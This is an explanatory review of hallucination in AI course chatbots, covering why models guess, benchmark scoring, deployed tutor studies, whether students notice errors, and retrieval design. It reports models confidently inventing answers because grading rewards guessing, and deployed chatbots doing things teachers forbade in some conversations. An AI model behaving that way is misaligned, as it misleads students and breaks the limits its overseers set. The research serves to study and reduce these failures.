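# Hallucination in AI tutoring assistants: filtering wrong answers and testing when to give none

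## What is a hallucination in a course chatbot, and why does it happen?

A course chatbot uses a large language model to answer students' questions about one particular course. It draws on the syllabus, slides, readings and lecture transcripts that the instructor has approved. Taneja, Maiti and colleagues (2024), in *Jill Watson*, describe one from the Georgia Institute of Technology that ran on GPT-3.5 and answered questions about both deadlines and the subject itself. Such chatbots sometimes give a student a wrong date or an invented rule, worded as smoothly as a correct answer. Researchers call this a hallucination, which is a fluent statement by a model that is false or unsupported by the source it should rely on.

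A language model writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model takes in the text so far (the chatbot's instructions, any documents, the student's question) and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Developers shape these probabilities first in pretraining, where they adjust the model until it predicts the text of a very large corpus well, and then in post-training, where they use example answers and scores to adjust it further so that it follows instructions. Nothing in the process of generating an answer looks up the deadline or checks the finished sentence against the facts, unless the chatbot's builder adds a step that does.

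The same training teaches a model fluency more easily than truth, because every sentence in the corpus carries information about grammar, while very few bear on any given fact. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that errors were easier to spot in older and weaker language models, which often produced plain nonsense. A wrong deadline from a current model reads just like a right one. Students are badly placed to tell the difference. Lian (2025), in *Machine Assistant with Reliable Knowledge*, observes this of students with little background in a subject, who lack the means to check the answer and often asked for that reason.

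### Truth and support

The definition above combines two different faults. An answer can be false, or it can make a claim that the supplied course material does not support, whether or not that claim is true.

Suppose a student asks when Assignment 2 is due, and the deadline is in fact Friday 16 October.

| | The course material supports the answer | The course material does not support the answer |
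|---|---|---|
| **The answer is true** | The date in the syllabus is Friday 16 October, and the chatbot gives it. | The syllabus has no date for Assignment 2. The chatbot answers "Friday 16 October" and happens to be right. |
| **The answer is false** | The date in the syllabus is still Monday 12 October, because the instructor moved the deadline and did not update the file. The chatbot repeats the old date. | The syllabus has no date for Assignment 2. The chatbot answers "Wednesday 14 October". |

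Only the top left cell is free of hallucination. The outdated syllabus is an awkward case because the chatbot worked as its builder intended and the mistake is in the document. The student still gets the wrong deadline, and comparing the answer with its source won't reveal the problem. The lucky guess isn't much better, because the same process will produce a wrong date for some other assignment, and the student has no page to check that date against.

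Researchers do not always label these faults the same way. Alansari and Luqman call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source does not contain. Their example is a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*. Answering "Charles Dickens" is an intrinsic hallucination. Answering "Jane Austen" and adding that she finished the manuscript in 1797 is an extrinsic one, even though the added detail may well be accurate. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality, so a true statement would not count. Two studies can therefore report very different hallucination rates for the same set of answers.

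A chatbot's answer can be true of the subject but wrong for the course. For example, some textbooks count zero as a natural number, while others start at one. Some use the symbol ⊂ for any subset, others only for a subset smaller than the whole set. If a chatbot follows a different textbook's convention, it says nothing false about mathematics, but the student may still lose the mark. Similarly, it may give a deadline that is correct for a parallel section of the course or for last year's. Checking against an encyclopedia would not reveal the errors over zero or the subset symbol. Only checking against the course material would, which is a good reason to require that answers be supported by that material as well as true.

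The course can also be right when the popular account is wrong. Lian, who built a course assistant for engineering students, asked language models to explain lift on a wing. They answered that air moves faster over the top because it has to reach the trailing edge at the same time as the air below. Professors had corrected this false explanation in class, but it is common in the text that models learn from.

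### Three kinds of question, three authorities

What settles whether an answer is right depends on what the student asked.

The syllabus is the authority on course logistics (deadlines, grading rules, late policies). The instructor sets these by writing them down, so a model's general knowledge can't supply them, however large the model. Jill Watson's predecessor handled only logistics, using a database that stored details such as the deadline and submission policy for each assignment and exam. Jill Watson answers from the course documents. When a student asked about Mini-Project 2, it gave Monday 25 September 2023 at 9 am and cited page 13 of the syllabus.

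For concepts, the authority is the course's readings, slides and lectures. The chatbot's general knowledge is also useful, since a student who did not follow the textbook's explanation may want a different one, but it can introduce conventions that differ from the course's.

An answer to an exercise has to be checked against a correct calculation, since the course material may give the method but not the result. A chatbot can quote the right formula from the right page and still get the arithmetic wrong. Alansari and Luqman give the example of answering 50 to 5 + 5 × 5, when the correct answer is 30. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and each time it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, counted letters reliably. Working step by step fixes that sort of mistake, but it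 can't produce a deadline that the model has never received.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology give the most developed account of why a model produces a date when it could decline to answer. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Kalai, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

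Part of their explanation concerns pretraining. Consider an easier task than writing: given a candidate statement, decide whether it is valid or an error. Any language model can serve as the judge, by accepting a statement when the model assigns it a probability above some cut-off. If a model judges badly, it must also write badly, and the authors turn this into a bound:

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

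Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and err_iiv is the share of statements the model misjudges when half are valid and half are random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous candidates. For a birthday, |V|/|E| is only 1/364, because one date is right and 364 are wrong. δ measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the cut-off, and ordinary pretraining makes it small.

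The bound implies a high error rate on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other birthdays, so the judge does poorly on any birthday missing from the training data, and err is large. A rule of thumb follows from the bound. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The model can learn Einstein's birthday because it appears so often. By this argument, the model should do even worse on course deadlines, which also follow no useful pattern, because this term's date cannot be in a corpus that the developers assembled before the instructor chose it.

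Whether hallucination is avoidable depends on how it is defined. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates. Their definition, which doesn't count "I don't know" as a hallucination, seems better for a course chatbot. A student who reads "I don't know" can email the instructor, but would have no reason to after reading a false date.

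Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training does not teach models to decline because of how models are graded. Most benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, award one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including a blank. A student who is 30% sure of an answer expects 0.3 points from writing it down and none from leaving it blank, so it is always better to guess. A model that always guesses will therefore score higher than an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but its scoring guide may still rank an admission of ignorance below a passable answer that contains a hallucination.

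The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2025) makes the same complaint and adds that the incentive affects laboratories as well as models. The firm also allows an exception that matters for courses. An attempt at code that might fail is still useful, because running the code shows whether it works, but a made-up fact can't be checked that way.

Human feedback probably adds to the problem. During post-training, people compare answers and developers train the model toward the ones they prefer. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of not knowing. But Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that the same kind of training reduces common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. Nobody has cleanly separated how much of today's guessing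 comes from raters and how much from benchmarks.

### How far current models differ

Language models differ in how often they guess, so guessing can't be explained simply by their being language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall with 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis runs the test and gives the models no documents or search tools. It instructs them to answer only if they are confident and tells them that declining is better than being wrong.

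The firm reports a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it as

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly. It measures how often the model guessed wrongly when it could have declined. It differs from the share of all answers that are wrong because the formula leaves out correct answers.

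In November 2026 the rate for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was 59%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. These figures can be compared with each other but not with those from 2025, because Artificial Analysis (2026) had just replaced the questions that had become too easy with new ones.

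Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of all questions correctly and was wrong on 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 was wrong on 50% of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Combined with the net score of 48 (correct minus incorrect) that the firm gives, this implies that it was right on about 65% of all questions and wrong on about 17%. Opus 5.5 therefore gave more right answers than Carbon, but also more than three times as many wrong ones. On these numbers, an instructor who fears false deadlines more than unanswered questions would prefer Carbon.

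Greater capability does not by itself lower the hallucination rate. Jackson and colleagues found in 2025 that general intelligence scores predicted this rate poorly, and recent releases are consistent with that finding. GPT-6.2 Astra scores higher overall than GPT-6 Astra, whose hallucination rate was 50%, and Carbon scores higher than Argon.

These percentages are relevant when the syllabus has no answer and the model must either decline or answer from memory. None of them is an error rate for a course chatbot, which has the syllabus to work from.

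### Where a safeguard can act

A builder can intervene at four points between a student's question and what the student does next, and Jill Watson includes an intervention at each.

The system can improve the model's input before the model generates an answer. Jill Watson uses the earlier conversation to rewrite "When is it due?" as "When is Assignment 2 due?", sorts the question by type, and searches the course material for relevant passages.

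After drafting an answer, the system can test it. Jill Watson uses an entailment check, which determines whether the passages logically support the draft. For an exercise, the equivalent is to redo the calculation.

The system can decline to answer. If the passages do not contain the answer, Jill Watson's instructions tell the model to say that it doesn't know.

Once an answer is displayed, the remaining check is the reader. Jill Watson cites the document and page, and if a draft answer fails the entailment check, it still shows the student the draft with a warning that confidence is low. Lian's assistant also lets students rate answers and instructors rewrite them, then adds the corrected versions to the documents it searches when answering later questions.

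## How often do course chatbots give wrong answers, and do students notice?

Measuring how often a course chatbot misleads students requires records of real conversations. In *EduWild*, Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,726 conversations through an online training programme in which college teachers built their own chatbots. The teachers used Playlab, a nonprofit platform where users write a chatbot's instructions in ordinary language, attach files such as a syllabus or rubric, and share a link to the chatbot.

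Most of the 217 chatbots had no users besides the teachers in the programme. The analysis covers the 35 that had other users, and the 900 conversations their intended users held with them between February 2025 and July 2026. Of these 35 chatbots, 28 were for students and 32 had at least one file attached.

The researchers drew up 29 codes for labelling the conversations, each for one kind of failure. Two of them independently labelled the same 45 conversations and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled their differences and then had GPT-5.6 Sol label the rest as an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. On the 45 conversations, the judge agreed with the settled labels at 0.85, but that figure pools all 29 codes. If incorrect content was as common in the sample as in the whole set, only four or five of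 the 45 conversations contained any, which is too few to show how well the judge detects false statements.

### Errors in deployed chatbots

The chatbot gave incorrect content in 91 of the 900 conversations, or 10.1%. This category covers false, invented or miscalculated statements, and cases where the chatbot marked a student's answer incorrectly. Skipped workflow steps were more than five times as common, at 53.8%. For example, the chatbot might omit both the opening check-in and the closing summary that a teacher had asked for. Some of these lapses may be due to the users rather than the chatbot, because 28% of the conversations consisted of a single exchange, which leaves little room for a closing summary. In 16.6% of conversations, the chatbot did something the teacher had explicitly forbidden.

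The 10.1% is the share of conversations with at least one error. The typical user sent three messages, so the share of individual answers that were wrong is probably lower. Five of the 35 chatbots account for 56.4% of the conversations, and half of the 35 had fewer than ten conversations each, so the figure mostly describes a few popular chatbots.

The code closest to an unsupported claim is "grounding failure", in which the chatbot ignores or misreads material the teacher supplied. Liu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that has the teacher's rubric but grades an essay against generic criteria. Only six of the 29 codes occurred in more than 10% of conversations, and grounding failure was not one of them.

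Its true rate could be higher, because the coding relied on the conversation and the teacher's written instructions. Without the attached syllabus, a judge usually can't tell that a deadline is false. The count of incorrect content has the same weakness, and both codes could miss a date that the chatbot guessed correctly.

*Leveraging RAG-Enhanced Large Language Models for Engineering Education* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second deployed tutor, used in two engineering courses at the Georgia Institute of Technology in fall 2025. The tutor used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system finds relevant passages and the model writes its answer from them. The researchers graded stored conversations from 116 volunteers by hand, giving a pass or fail on several criteria, including whether the tutor had its facts right and whether it judged the student's own solution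 correctly. The tutor passed more than 90% of the time on the key measures. Only a rough comparison with *EduWild* is possible because the criteria and courses differ, but neither result suggests that errors are rare enough to ignore or common enough to make the chatbots useless.

### A wrapper made of instructions

Liu and colleagues then tried to reduce the six types of failure with rates above 10%, including incorrect content. They built a wrapper, software that adds text to the model's input without changing the teacher's instructions. Before a conversation starts, the model extracts a list of what the student has to do from those instructions, with a supporting quotation for each item. It then opens the conversation by briefly introducing its role. For every later reply, the model receives the teacher's instructions, the list, the conversation so far and six short prompts, one for each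 type of failure.

The prompt meant to prevent incorrect content tells the model to claim no more than the evidence supports. The model should separate facts it can see from general knowledge and from details it cannot verify. When the evidence is insufficient, it should state the uncertainty and help with the part it can support. The model writes each reply in one pass, with no check afterwards.

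For the test, the researchers recruited 200 American college students through Prolific, which supplies paid research participants. They randomly assigned each student to one of the ten most-used chatbots, either in its original form or with the wrapper. Participants read a one-sentence scenario, played the student it described and chatted for at least three minutes.

| Failure | 900 real conversations | Role-play, original chatbot | Role-play, with wrapper |
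|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped workflow step | 53.8% | 43.9% | 32.2% |
| No explanation of what the chatbot can do | 33.4% | 6.9% | 0.9% |
| Too much information at once | 27.1% | 39.7% | 7.6% |
| Several questions at once | 21.1% | 27.7% | 1.1% |
| Forbidden action | 16.6% | 12.1% | 5.0% |
| Incorrect content | 10.1% | 10.3% | 2.1% |

The average number of target failures per conversation fell 65.2%, from 1.406 to 0.489. Incorrect content fell by about eight percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 14.1. Each group had 100 people, so this means roughly ten conversations in one group and two in the other, and the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size.

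Four of the ten chatbots answered questions about syllabuses and course logistics. According to the appendix, however, the model received only the names of the teacher's files, not their contents, with or without the wrapper. (The main text calls the unwrapped chatbots duplicates of the originals, which would normally have had the files, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.) A chatbot that can't open the syllabus can avoid giving a false deadline only by giving no deadline, unless the date is in its instructions. Incorrect content may therefore have fallen partly because the chatbots gave fewer specific answers. None of the six target codes applies when a chatbot leaves a question open because it lacks the file. The experiment is good evidence that instructions can make a model more careful, but it does not show how many useful answers were lost as a result.

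The wrapper also raised the share of conversations in which chatbots gave away a full solution too early, from 6.0% to 9.8%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the prompts discouraging excessive questioning led the model to answer sooner.

### Whether students notice

An error rate of 10% would matter less if students caught the errors. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether students do in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make particular factual errors about the topics participants were studying. The 177 participants, college students and other adult learners, worked through practice problems on an online course site resembling Coursera and asked the chatbot for help whenever they liked.

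Participants had favourable conditions for catching the errors. They had an online textbook and a search engine, and could report a problem with a button under every reply. The researchers asked them to use the button, which in effect warned them that the chatbot might be wrong, and paid a small bonus for reports.

Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?*, a 2025 release from Stevens Institute of Technology, Tiffany Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60 to 66% of the same problems right.

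People can notice an error without pressing a button, so 15% probably understates how many errors they noticed. The drop in accuracy suggests the gap is small, since learners who saw through a wrong explanation could have used the textbook to correct themselves. The study was quasi-experimental, meaning it lacked full random assignment, and the researchers used statistical modelling to estimate the errors' effects. The practice scores come from the same session as the errors, so they can't show how long a false belief lasts. Li and colleagues do report that undetected errors harmed learning and lowered self-efficacy, a learner's belief in their ability to do the work.

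Participants' accounts of how they checked answers help explain the low figure. Some compared each reply with what they already knew and looked further only if the two conflicted, which works for experts but not for beginners. Others assumed the chatbot knew better than they did, particularly on new topics, and accepted its answers without checking. Participants who trusted the chatbot less correctly reported errors more often.

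Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. When the chatbot was wrong, practice scores fell further for women and for people who knew less statistics. Li advises instructors to consider keeping such chatbots away from students who are new to a concept, and introducing them later, when students know the basics and are revising for a test. This would protect the most vulnerable learners, but it would also withhold the chatbot when many students most want an explanation.

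### Why another experiment found learning despite errors

At the same conference in July 2025, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues presented *When LLMs Hallucinate*, whose results look much less alarming. They ran a preregistered randomised trial with 252 learners on an online maths tutoring platform, each of whom worked on twelve problems. One group received accurate feedback written by a language model. A second group received feedback that contained errors half the time, a third received feedback that always contained errors, and a fourth received no feedback. The researchers measured learning by asking identical questions before and after each lesson.

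Learners who received only wrong feedback improved significantly more than learners who received none, as did those who received accurate feedback. The group with only wrong feedback also spent more time on the tasks and reported more confusion than the group without feedback. Learners rated feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained, and those with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed something was wrong, spent longer on the problem and learned from the extra effort.

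The researchers' published summary gives two incompatible accounts of how useful learners found the feedback. According to one sentence, the group whose feedback was always wrong rated it as more useful than the other two feedback groups rated theirs. According to a later sentence, perceived usefulness fell as errors increased. In either case, a learner's opinion of the feedback was a poor guide to how much that learner had gained, which is a reason to distrust satisfaction surveys as evidence that a course chatbot works.

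Part of the disagreement with Li and colleagues comes from what each team compared. The statistics experiment compared a chatbot that made errors with one that didn't. In the maths trial, the group given accurate feedback and the group given feedback that was always wrong both outperformed the group given none. This doesn't establish that the two feedback groups learned equally well, because a bad source can be better than nothing and still be far worse than a good one.

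The studies also differed in their errors. Li's team wrote each error about the topic participants were trying to learn. In the maths trial, the errors came from a language model's feedback on how to solve a problem, and a worked explanation with a mistake in one line may still teach the method. Learners in that trial could also compare the feedback with their own attempt, while someone who asks a chatbot what a statistical term means often has nothing to compare the reply with.

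How often the source is wrong probably matters too. People can easily recognise feedback as bad when it is wrong every time. The statistics chatbot made only some errors, and its correct answers would have given people reason to trust the wrong ones. The maths group that received half-wrong feedback is the closer match to the chatbot's users, and it is the only feedback group for which Steinbach and colleagues do not report a significant gain. With about 63 people per group, that could be chance, so it doesn't establish that occasional errors are worse than constant ones.

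The statistics experiment deserves more weight for an instructor choosing a course chatbot, because its setup is close to how students would use one. Learners asked their own questions and had a textbook alongside the chatbot, which made errors only some of the time. The maths trial shows that an error does not always ruin a lesson, especially when the learner has already tried the problem.

### When students know the subject

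Students can do much better when they are given a finished solution and asked whether it is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics problems with solutions written by OpenAI's GPT-5.1, now an older model. Two problems were in mechanics and two in electricity and magnetism, and one solution in each pair was wrong. All the students had taken, or were taking, a course in at least one of the two subjects. They judged each solution without AI tools and rated their confidence.

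The wrong solutions in the survey were for two questions on which GPT-5.1 had given the same wrong answer most of the time. The researchers had first given it screenshots of 46 questions from two standard concept tests, 100 times each. It chose the right answer in 76% of attempts in mechanics and 57% in electricity and magnetism.

Students accepted the wrong solutions in only 6 of 76 judgements (7.9%) but rejected correct ones in 16 of 76 (21.1%). One sentence in the paper's results says students were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, but these counts show the opposite. The paper's conclusion that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinations also seems too strong, since these students caught 92% of them.

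The survey's 92% is also a poor guide to everyday use, because half of the solutions in the survey were wrong and the students' only job was to judge them. If a chatbot gave 100 answers and ten were wrong, students judging at the survey's rates would reject nine of the ten wrong answers and 19 of the 90 right ones, so about two-thirds of the answers they rejected would be correct. Few students would stay that suspicious for a whole term, and those who did would lose much of the help the chatbot offers.

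Students who used AI more often did worse at judging the solutions (a rank correlation of −0.364, p = 0.025). Students who were more confident that they could spot hallucinations also tended to do worse, though this result was not statistically significant (p = 0.066). With 38 people and four problems each, both findings are tentative. The first seems at odds with the statistics experiment, in which people with little chatbot experience reported fewer errors. The two measures differ, though, because reporting an error during a lesson also depends on deciding to check. Neither study shows that using AI more makes people better or worse at spotting errors.

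At least one result falls between 15% and 92%. Deutsch and Oca cite a 2024 study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants missed the errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in nearly 40% of cases. The tasks differ too much to average these figures, but the results are consistent with people catching more errors when they know the subject and are deliberately looking for mistakes. A student asking a course chatbot about this week's new topic often doesn't know the subject and isn't looking for mistakes.

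### An accurate tutor may still fail to help

Removing every error would not guarantee that students learn more. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, ran a randomised trial at the University of Maryland in fall 2025 with 2,379 students and 30 instructors. Half of the instructors added a tutor to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The tutor ran on GPT-4o and used RAG to answer from material the instructor had selected. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and recorded participation on the course site by 0.90. The researchers collected grades, site activity, students' exchanges with the tutor and surveys, but do not list the accuracy of its answers among their measures. They suggest that the tutor displaced other learning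 activities. Wrong answers are an unlikely explanation, because only about 15% of the students with access used the tutor (Palmer, 2026, *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*). If it had no effect on the others, its users' grades would have had to fall by about 2.5 standard deviations to produce the average loss. The losses also appeared among students who never used the tutor, according to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, and displacement does not easily explain that either. The education professor Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, argues that such low use leaves the paper's main claims unsupported. The record of what students asked for is easier to interpret. About 74% of requests sought information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% sought feedback on the student's own work. A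 tutor could answer all of those requests correctly and still give students very little practice.

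## How does retrieval from course material reduce errors, and where does it fail?

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces errors by giving the model an easier task. To give this term's deadline, for example, the model only has to repeat the date from a passage the software has found, rather than recall it from memory. This works if the search finds the right passage and the model reports it accurately. If either step fails, the student may still see a confident answer with a citation.

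Jill Watson is a useful example because Taneja and colleagues describe its search in detail. It ran on GPT-3.5 in 2024, so its scores are out of date, but newer course chatbots search in much the same way. Suppose a student has been asking Jill Watson about Assignment 2 and types "When is it due?"

### Preparing the course material

Before students ask any questions, Jill Watson extracts the text from the instructor's PDF files and groups the paragraphs on each page into passages of at least 500 characters, or about 90 to 100 words. Neighbouring passages overlap by 50%, so a sentence at the end of one passage also appears in the next, with the text that follows it. The chatbot stores each passage with its document name and page number, which it needs later for citations.

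GPT-3.5 then cleans up the text, repairs badly extracted tables, and writes a short heading and a summary for each passage. The summary can put facts from several lines into one sentence, such as when a syllabus names an exam on one line and gives its date on another. But the chatbot later answers from the cleaned text, so if GPT-3.5 attaches a date to the wrong row while repairing a table, the chatbot will rely on the wrong date.

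Builders differ on how to split documents. *A Generative AI-Empowered Digital Tutor for Higher Education Courses* (Reicher, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) describes a tutor at Tel Aviv University that uses 1,000-character passages with no overlap. *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani, 2026) reports that overlap brought no measurable benefit and made the index more expensive. That test used general-knowledge questions, so the result may not apply to syllabuses, but a 50% overlap roughly doubles the number of passages to store and search.

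Slides and recordings need extra preparation before a text search can cover them. For a robotics course in Münster, Kahl, Löffler and colleagues (*Evaluating the Impact of Advanced LLM Techniques on AI-Lecture Tutors*, 2024) transcribed the lecture audio and had GPT-4 describe the figures on the slides. Without a transcript, a text search can't find a deadline that the instructor only mentioned aloud.

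### Ranking passages by similarity

Jill Watson searches with the rewritten question "When is Assignment 2 due?" because the original, "When is it due?", could match any deadline in the course. It compares the rewritten question with every stored passage.

To make the comparison, the software converts each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Jill Watson uses one model, called an encoder, for questions and another for passages. Their developers trained the two together on pairs of questions and passages, adjusting them until matching pairs had similar embeddings and mismatched pairs did not. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings:

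cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the question's embedding and p is the passage's. The dot product q · p multiplies the numbers in matching positions and adds the results, while ‖q‖ and ‖p‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the question is (4, 3) and the passage with the deadline is (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. A passage about neural networks at (0, 5) would score 15/25, or 0.60.

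Jill Watson computes this score for each passage's text and for its summary, and uses the higher of the two. It then keeps the 20 passages with the highest scores.

A passage can get a high similarity score without answering the question. For example, "Assignment 3 is due on Friday 30 October" is very similar to a question about when Assignment 2 is due. Keyword search can help because it ranks exact matches higher. The standard method, BM25, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare ones. Many systems use hybrid search, which combines keyword search with embeddings.

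The best retrieval method depends on the documents. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, tested 477 questions about an undergraduate maths textbook, each with one correct page. BM25 ranked that page first 57.9% of the time, ahead of three of the five embedding models. The best embedding model ranked it first 68.6% of the time and in the top ten 99.4% of the time. But on a collection of syllabuses, *A Locally Deployed RAG-Based Academic Advising System for Course Selection* (2026) found that embeddings often did better than both BM25 and a hybrid with fixed weights.

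### Reranking and limiting the search

Many systems add a reranker, a slower model that reorders the best candidates. A common type, the cross-encoder, processes the question and a passage together, so it can detect that the passage is about the wrong assignment. *BLADE* (2026), a course assistant, retrieves 50 candidates and uses a language model to filter the top 20 for relevance. Jill Watson has no reranker and relies on the cosine scores.

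The evidence on reranking is mixed. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a purpose-built reranker significantly improved the chance of finding the right article. Chen and colleagues prompted GPT-4o mini, a general-purpose model, to reorder the top five textbook pages. The share of questions with the correct page in first place fell from 68.6% to 59.3%, and the model sometimes listed pages that the search had not returned. Chen and colleagues advise against using a general-purpose model for reranking.

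Reordering search results does not help if the best match comes from another course. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (Shapiro and Lindemann, 2026) describes CourseChat, a tutor at the University of Lethbridge in Canada that runs on the university's own computers and serves six course offerings. All six share one language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, but each has its own collection of documents. Two sections of the same course can therefore have different deadlines without the search mixing them up. Instructors can also limit the search to one module. If the module contains nothing relevant, CourseChat may search the rest of that offering, and it tells the student when it does.

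Within these limits, CourseChat combines embeddings with keyword search, then reranks the results with a cross-encoder. It favours original readings and lectures over model-generated study aids. In tests covering five of the offerings, all 400 conversational turns stayed within the correct course material.

A system should limit the search to the learner's course before it ranks documents. *CHSR-RRF* (2026), a search method for educational material, removes documents from outside the learner's curriculum before it computes any scores. If a system ranked everything first, documents from other courses could fill the top 20 before it discarded them. Keeping a separate collection for each course doesn't help if someone uploads last year's syllabus to this year's course, and it doesn't stop the model from adding something it learned in training.

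### Writing the answer

Jill Watson sends GPT-3.5 the five highest-ranked passages, the conversation and the current date, which the model needs to answer questions such as "What is due this week?" The instructions tell the model to answer only from those passages. Jill Watson then uses another prompt to classify the reply as an answer or a refusal, such as "I don't know".

After a refusal, the system tries the next five passages, and continues until it gets an answer or has used all 20. If Assignment 2's deadline is in the eighth passage, the system should answer "I don't know" from the first batch and give the date from the second. It then runs the entailment check on that answer.

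Working in batches keeps each input short. Bennani found that answer quality fell once the passages exceeded about 2,500 tokens, although the test used a small model. The study of academic advising also found that adding text could increase the risk of hallucination.

The loop has two drawbacks. When the course material contains no answer, GPT-3.5 can mistake a related passage for one in any of the four batches. If it made that mistake on 5% of batches, and the batches were independent, it would give an unsupported answer to about 19% of such questions (1 − 0.95⁴). The loop also stops at the first answer. If the syllabus ranks third and an announcement extending the deadline ranks seventh, GPT-3.5 will answer from the syllabus and never receive the announcement.

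### Jill Watson's 150-question test

Taneja and colleagues compared Jill Watson with its older, database-driven predecessor and with OpenAI's Assistants service, which also searched uploaded files. Four students wrote 150 questions from the syllabus, e-book and video transcripts of a course on AI, deliberately including some that the material did not answer. Human graders marked each response as pass or fail, then gave each failure one or more labels.

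| | Passed | Failed | Harmful | Confusing | Suspected retrieval problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill Watson | 115 (76.7%) | 35 | 2 | 22 | 20 |
| OpenAI Assistants | 47 (31.3%) | 103 | 17 | 75 | 70 |
| Older Jill Watson | 39 (26.0%) | 111 | not reported | 67 | not reported |

The published table gives the failure types as percentages of each system's failures, which hides much of the difference. Harmful answers, meaning misleading ones that could hurt a student, made up 5.7% of Jill Watson's failures and 16.5% of the Assistants service's. Those percentages differ by a factor of about three, but they correspond to 2 and 17 answers out of 150. (A news page from Georgia Tech that cites the same study gives pass rates of 78.7% and 30.7%. The counts here follow the paper.)

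Both newer systems used the same version of GPT-3.5, so a better model can't explain the gap. But the new Jill Watson also had cleaned passages, summaries, rewritten questions, explicit permission to say "I don't know" and up to four attempts at each question, and the test doesn't show how much each of these contributed. Taneja and colleagues could only guess how OpenAI's service worked. They also don't say how many of the 150 questions were unanswerable, so some of the new Jill Watson's advantage may come from declining more often. The older Jill Watson was at a disadvantage because its database held only course logistics.

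The test didn't include a version of Jill Watson without retrieval, so it can't show how much retrieval itself helps. Chen and colleagues compared models with and without retrieval on their maths textbook, scoring answers from 0 to 1 by their word overlap with a reference answer. GPT-4o mini scored 0.475 without retrieval and between 0.514 and 0.552 with it. A weaker model that ran on local hardware improved more, from 0.276 to 0.384.

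These gains are modest, probably because language models' training already covers much undergraduate maths. Word overlap is also a crude measure, since two correct proofs may share few words. The benefit should be far larger for deadlines, because the model has no other source for them.

The maths results also suggest that retrieving a nearby but wrong passage does less harm when a student asks about a concept than when they ask about logistics. When the best search ranked the wrong page first, that page came from the correct chapter 63.3% of the time, so a student looking for a proof might still learn something from the theorem on the page before. But a student who asks for a deadline and gets the one in the next row of the table has the wrong date.

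### Real questions are harder to search for

The textbook questions were easier to match to the correct page than most real questions, because GPT-4o mini had written them from the pages. On average, they shared 72% of their words with the correct page. Students often use different words or don't mention the topic at all.

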